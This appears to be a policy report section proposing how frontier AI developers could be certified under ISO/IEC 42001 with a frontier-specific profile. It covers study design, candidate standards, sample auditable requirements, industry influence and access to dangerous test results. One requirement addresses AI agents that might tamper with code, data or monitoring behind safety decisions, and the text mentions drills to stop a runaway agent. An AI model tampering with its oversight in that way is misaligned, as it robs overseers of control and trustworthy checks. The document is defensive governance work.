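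Measuring the effect on catastrophes directly is close to impossible. Suppose there were 20 frontier developers, half of them certified, and that certification cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe at each one from 1% to 0.5%. Over five years, each group would accumulate 50 company-years:

chance of no catastrophe in either group = 0.99^50 × 0.995^50 ≈ 0.47

Even if certification had halved the risk, researchers would have nothing to compare nearly half the time. A single catastrophe in one group would not be enough to show whether certification reduces risk either.

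A workable study would therefore need outcomes that are more common than severe harm but plausibly linked to it. Researchers could measure how many releases went ahead before testing was finished, how long staff took to stop a simulated runaway agent, and how many planted flaws the company found in its safeguards. Outsiders should run these drills, because a company's own incident count depends on how hard it looks for incidents.

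The study would also need a fair comparison group. The companies that advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certification include some of the world's largest AI developers, so comparing them with small start-ups would reveal little about the standard. Random selection avoids this problem. Capital & Main, a California news outlet, describes a study of workplace safety inspections that the state's regulator assigned at random in high-hazard industries. In the four years after an inspection, injury claims at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and workers' compensation costs by 26%, relative to the comparison group. The design is worth copying, but the figures are not evidence for certification because they come from government inspections.

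A developer could randomise the order in which its own teams join the management system, although nobody can assign frontier developers to certification at random. It might draw lots to decide which six of twelve research teams enter the certification scope in January and which six enter a year later, and run the same drills on all twelve. Some teams in the second group would probably copy good ideas from the first, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

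The researchers should also record how closely each team follows the written procedures. Otherwise, averaging in teams that ignore the system could hide a real benefit in the teams that use it. With only six teams on each side, the study could detect only a large effect, so several developers would have to pool their results and agree beforehand to publish them even if disappointing.

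## Adding a frontier-specific profile to the general standard

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the example developer can limit certification to its API and set a lax threshold for its new model. A profile adapts a general standard to one kind of organisation, technology or risk. A profile for companies that train frontier models could remove some of that freedom without changing the rest of the management system.

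An auditor can enforce a profile only if it contains requirements, which ISO words with "shall". Many profiles contain only recommendations, worded with "should", and ignoring these is not a nonconformity.

### The privacy extension to ISO/IEC 27001

Privacy is a useful precedent. A company certified to ISO/IEC 27001 may protect personal data well and still collect far more than it needs, because that standard covers security. In 2019, ISO and IEC published a privacy extension, ISO/IEC 27701. According to ISMS.online's *Everything You Need to Know About the ISO 27701:2025 Standard Update*, the extension built on ISO/IEC 27001 and its companion ISO/IEC 27002, and added guidance for two roles. Controllers decide why and how to use personal data, as an airline does with its passenger records. Processors handle data for someone else, like the cloud company that stores those records.

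BSI explains that the extension depended on having the security management system in place. According to Revera's *The New ISO/IEC 27701:2025*, companies in practice needed certification under both standards. Private certification bodies audited the two together. The certificate typically named ISO/IEC 27701 and the company's role as controller or processor, so a customer could tell that the audit had covered privacy.

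In October 2025, ISO and IEC turned ISO/IEC 27701 from an extension of ISO/IEC 27001 into a standard that companies can use on its own. DNV's *Updated version of ISO/IEC 27701 standard released* explains that the new edition consists of existing elements from the old extension and the two security standards it was built on. Separating privacy from security therefore meant repeating general requirements that the extension had borrowed from those standards. It also complicated the changeover for certified companies. DNV's *Revision of ISO/IEC 27701* reports that the international association of accreditation bodies needed longer than usual to write the transition rules.

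A frontier profile could follow the 2019 approach, keeping clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 and adding requirements to some of them. The certificate might then read "ISO/IEC 42001:2023 with the frontier profile, for the training, internal use and release of general-purpose models". It still wouldn't certify any model as safe, but a buyer would know from it that auditors had examined more than the API.

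### Candidates for a frontier profile

Five documents or projects could contribute to such a profile.

| Document | Written by | Stage | Guidance or auditable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | NIST | Published July 2024 | Guidance |
| Berkeley profile | Researchers at UC Berkeley | Version 1.1, January 2025 | Guidance |
| INCITS 594 | An American standards committee | Announced June 2026 | Undecided, at least in public |
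| ISO/IEC 42003 | SC 42 | In development | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | SC 42 | Proposed October 2024 | Guidance |

NIST's profile extends the agency's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A summary titled *NIST*, by a group that gave NIST input, counts 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions. Redoubt Forge's *NIST AI 600-1* describes the profile as an overlay because it adds detail to the framework without overriding any of it. The profile covers generative AI in general, so much of it is as relevant to a business that uses a chatbot as to a company that trains frontier models.

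The Berkeley profile is a better fit because Barrett and colleagues wrote it mainly for developers of large, state-of-the-art models. It adapts both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894, and lists nine high-priority steps as minimum expectations. One is to check the other steps before each go/no-go decision on a major stage or investment, which could include the start of a large training run. Another is to set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks. For this step, the profile cites NIST's advice that when catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the developer can manage them. The profile also recommends that developers record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did.

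But the Berkeley profile is only guidance, as are the ISO and NIST documents it builds on. ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023) describes the ISO document as something any organisation can customise, and the NIST document is voluntary. Version 1.1 of the profile also left AI agents for a later version, which is a serious gap for a company whose internal model works as an agent. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* calls version 1.1 the first annual update, and a second does not seem to have followed. In Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, the Berkeley team argues that standards for these models should be mandatory and include criteria for unacceptable risk.

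INCITS 594 is the only one of the five aimed specifically at frontier risks. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced the project, titled "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI", on 16 June. INCITS, the committee responsible, develops American information technology standards. The project covers the whole process of managing the distinct risks that the most advanced general-purpose systems pose to public safety and security, such as advanced cyber or biological threats. The head of the Frontier Model Forum endorsed the project in the announcement.

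By late July 2026, INCITS had most likely approved the project to develop this framework, but not a finished text. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), the agenda for a conference on 29 July, calls the framework "newly approved", but ANSI had invited people to help develop it only six weeks earlier, and its designation still had "202x" in place of a year.

ANSI has not made clear whether INCITS 594 will contain auditable requirements. The agenda describes it as complementing existing governance, so it could become an addition to a management system. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026) reports that speakers at the conference discussed how to check conformity for systems that update and retrain. That suggests some people interested in the project want a standard that companies can pass or fail.

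The two ISO/IEC projects are less specific. ISO/IEC 42003 is guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, is helping to write it and wants it to show how companies can use benchmarks throughout development, not only as a final check. Such guidance would support testing the example developer's new model while it is still in training, but it is for any organisation that uses the standard.

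In its proposal for TS 25568, SC 42 acknowledged that ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls for the risks of generative AI. ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024) proposes to cover objectives, risk sources, the parties who face the risks, and guidance on analysis, treatment and controls. TS 25568 would at least list help with weapons as a risk. The proposal's other examples include false answers, copyright infringement and leaks of sensitive information, but not loss of control. Its schedule ran to January 2027, but Genorma's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, an entry on a standards-tracking website, still shows the October 2024 ballot as the latest stage.

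SC 42 may eventually produce something closer to a frontier standard. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* reports that Gealy, of SaferAI, leads a preliminary work item on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. At the preliminary stage, a committee is still exploring whether and how to write a standard.

### Three sample requirements

None of these documents contains a finished requirement that an auditor could apply to a frontier developer. The three sample requirements below address the example developer's largest gaps, which are scope, thresholds and misalignment.

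An addition to clause 4.3 could prevent the company from leaving its most worrying models out of scope:

> The management system shall cover, from the start of training, every model that the organisation expects to be at least as capable as its best released model. It shall also cover every model that staff use to build, test or monitor other models. This applies whether or not the organisation plans to release the model.

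The auditor would compare the company's list of models with the records of its computing clusters. Suppose the clusters supplied 10 million chip-hours in a quarter, and the files for listed models account for 9.1 million. The auditor could ask what used the other 900,000, starting with the largest jobs. Many of the unexplained jobs will be small experiments, but an unlisted frontier training run would be hard to hide among them. The auditor would also check which models staff accounts can access.

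This requirement would cover both the internal model and the new one. The company could still certify its API under ISO/IEC 42001 alone, but it could not claim to meet the profile. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for American legislation from the advocacy group ARI, would similarly define deployment to include internal use.

An addition to clause 6.1.2 could deal with the lax criteria:

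> Before testing a model for a severe risk, the organisation shall record its limit, its reasons, and a baseline that does not rise as newer models appear. It shall test a version of the model that does not refuse requests, with the tools a foreseeable attacker would have. If the result exceeds the limit or is unclear, the organisation shall not release the model until a qualified outside evaluator has found the safeguards adequate.

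The evidence would be a dated approval of the criteria, a fingerprint of the weights tested, a log of the elicitation methods, and the evaluator's signed conclusion. An auditor could put these records in chronological order without any knowledge of virology.

The fixed baseline matters most here. In the uplift study, the gain over 2023 tools was 26 points, which exceeds even the lax team's limit of 20. The company could still raise its limit to 30 before the next study, and the only check on that would be the quality of its reasons.

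A profile could instead limit the estimated probability and severity of harm. In its comments on draft NIST guidance, GovAI advised against making deployment depend on such a limit and recommended allowing thresholds based on capabilities and adequate safeguards. That seems right for biological misuse, where a company can measure how much a model helps volunteers far better than it can estimate the number of attackers.

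The third requirement would add to clauses 8.1 and 9.1:

> If an AI agent could alter code, data or monitoring that a safety decision relies on, the organisation shall stage tampering attempts at least every three months and before giving the agent new permissions. People who do not operate the agent shall design the attempts. The organisation shall set a minimum detection rate. If the organisation cannot show that its controls meet that rate, it shall suspend the agent's access.

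An auditor could read the results, check that the agent could not edit them, and ask to watch a staged attempt. A small number of attempts leaves the detection rate uncertain. If the company stages 40 and its controls catch 34, the measured rate is 85%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 93% (a 95% confidence interval), so the company could not yet show that it meets a minimum of 80%. If the controls caught 340 out of 400, the range would narrow to 81% to 88%. These ranges assume that the attempts are independent and resemble what a misaligned model would do, so the auditor should ask who designed them and how much they varied.

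### An add-on or a separate standard

An add-on would suit the largest developers, since several already advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certification. They have internal auditors, management reviews and a procedure for correcting failures, and they could apply these to a missed test for biological-weapons risk. A separate standard would have to repeat the requirements for these processes, as the new privacy standard does, or omit them.

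The main drawback of an add-on is that it depends on the base standard. The privacy extension to ISO/IEC 27001 predated that standard's 2022 edition, and companies had to wait until 2025 for a version of the extension based on it. An add-on would also let companies accept any remaining risk, as the base standard does, unless it expressly restricted this, as the second sample requirement does. The same auditors would probably assess companies against it, and few of them have tested a model for dangerous capabilities.

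A developer could use a separate standard without getting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. That advantage is smaller here than it was for privacy, because there are few frontier developers, while privacy concerns almost every company. Starting with an add-on also leaves room to create a separate standard later.

### ISO or a faster body

An ISO standard would have the widest reach, because Chinese, European and American experts all take part in SC 42, but it would be slow to write and revise. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes a system with several tracks, which government AI safety institutes would keep consistent with one another.

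Something like this is starting to happen, though without much coordination. In October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute announced in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it would work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, but that it did not intend to impose requirements. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, but the current plan omits the federal oversight that the companies first included.

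Auditors will need criteria to audit against before any of these bodies is likely to finish. In September, six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. If each company writes its own minimum standards, these auditors will face the same problem as ISO auditors, and a company could pass by setting its standards low.

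California's SB 53 gives developers another reason to use a profile. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, and INCITS 594 would presumably count as a national one. The law only requires developers to describe their approach, so a developer could say that it uses ISO/IEC 42001 for general governance and no additional standard for severe risks.

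That description could still have consequences, because the same law penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework. If the example developer wrote that it follows a frontier profile, a skipped test could become a legal problem as well as a nonconformity. This might make companies wary of naming a demanding profile. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, describes the law as letting companies design their own practices and letting government verify their claims. It treats how detailed frameworks must be as one of the choices California still has to make. If the state expected a clause-by-clause account of the standards a developer uses, a vague reference to ISO/IEC 42001 would no longer be enough.

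It is probably best to divide the profile by how quickly its contents go out of date. ISO or INCITS could require a fixed baseline, an unrestricted test version and an outside evaluator, none of which depends on this year's models. A safety institute could separately publish the recommended tasks and elicitation methods and replace them every few months. Auditors would check that the developer had used the current list or justified an alternative.

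### Industry influence

The companies that a frontier standard would bind also have much of the expertise needed to write it. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) describes the forum as an industry-supported non-profit that draws on its member firms' technical knowledge. The forum's head endorsed INCITS 594 and chaired the July panel on it, alongside people from NIST, Microsoft and Berkeley. In SC 42, the proposed leader of TS 25568 works for Alibaba, which develops large general-purpose models. MLCommons repeats the saying that "standards are made by those in the room" when urging others to join.

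Rivals and critics worry about who would write the standard. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere has a commercial interest in saying so, but a standard written by market leaders could impose costs that only they can afford. Such a standard could also be too weak. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, whose proposal led to the three companies' plan, expected industry to provide most of the funding, because large-scale testing needs expensive computing power and scarce staff.

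It helps that INCITS 594 is open to government, academia and civil society. Its starting material may be a bigger problem, because it draws on the risk management processes that leading developers have published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that even the best of those commitments combined scored poorly on risk analysis, so a standard that only collected current best practice would still be weak on how much risk is acceptable. A simple test of the final text is whether it includes any important requirement that no leading developer already meets.

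ARI proposes a firmer separation, in which developers have input into standards but the government writes them. Regulators would review the minimum on a fixed cycle and could not let safety margins fall. This would reduce the companies' control, but it would require a law and a regulator with enough experts.

### Who may see dangerous test results

A full record of testing a model for biological-weapons risks could show an attacker which prompts work and which steps the model helps with most. Barrett and colleagues accept leaving such details out of public documents, especially if auditors or other suitable parties can still see them. But an ISO auditor may be unable to judge the biology, and every additional copy makes a leak more likely.

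Government evaluators are one alternative. On 5 May 2026, an American government centre signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The companies may provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, and evaluators from across the government may take part. But an international standard could not depend on this centre, because a Chinese developer is unlikely to give the American government an unrestricted model, and some European developers might refuse too. The profile should specify the qualifications, independence and security required of an evaluator instead of naming one.

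For the example developer's uplift study, access could work like this:

- The outside evaluator sees the tasks, prompts and full answers.
- The certification auditor sees the limit, the score, the dates, the fingerprint and the evaluator's signed conclusion.
- The public sees which threshold the company tested, whether the model reached it and what the company decided.

The auditor would then rely on the evaluator for the scientific judgments, but could still check that the evaluator was independent and had tested the right model weights. ARI proposes a similar division, in which accredited private firms could eventually check whether a developer follows its framework, but only the government could judge whether the framework is good enough.

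Other developers may also need some of the results. If the evaluator finds a way around the example developer's safeguards that would also work on competing models, the certification body's duty of confidentiality would normally stop the auditor from warning anyone. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a May workshop, treats information sharing among developers, researchers and governments as continuous work, separate from formal incident reports. A profile could require the developer to warn other developers through a secure channel, and the auditor could check the date of the warning.
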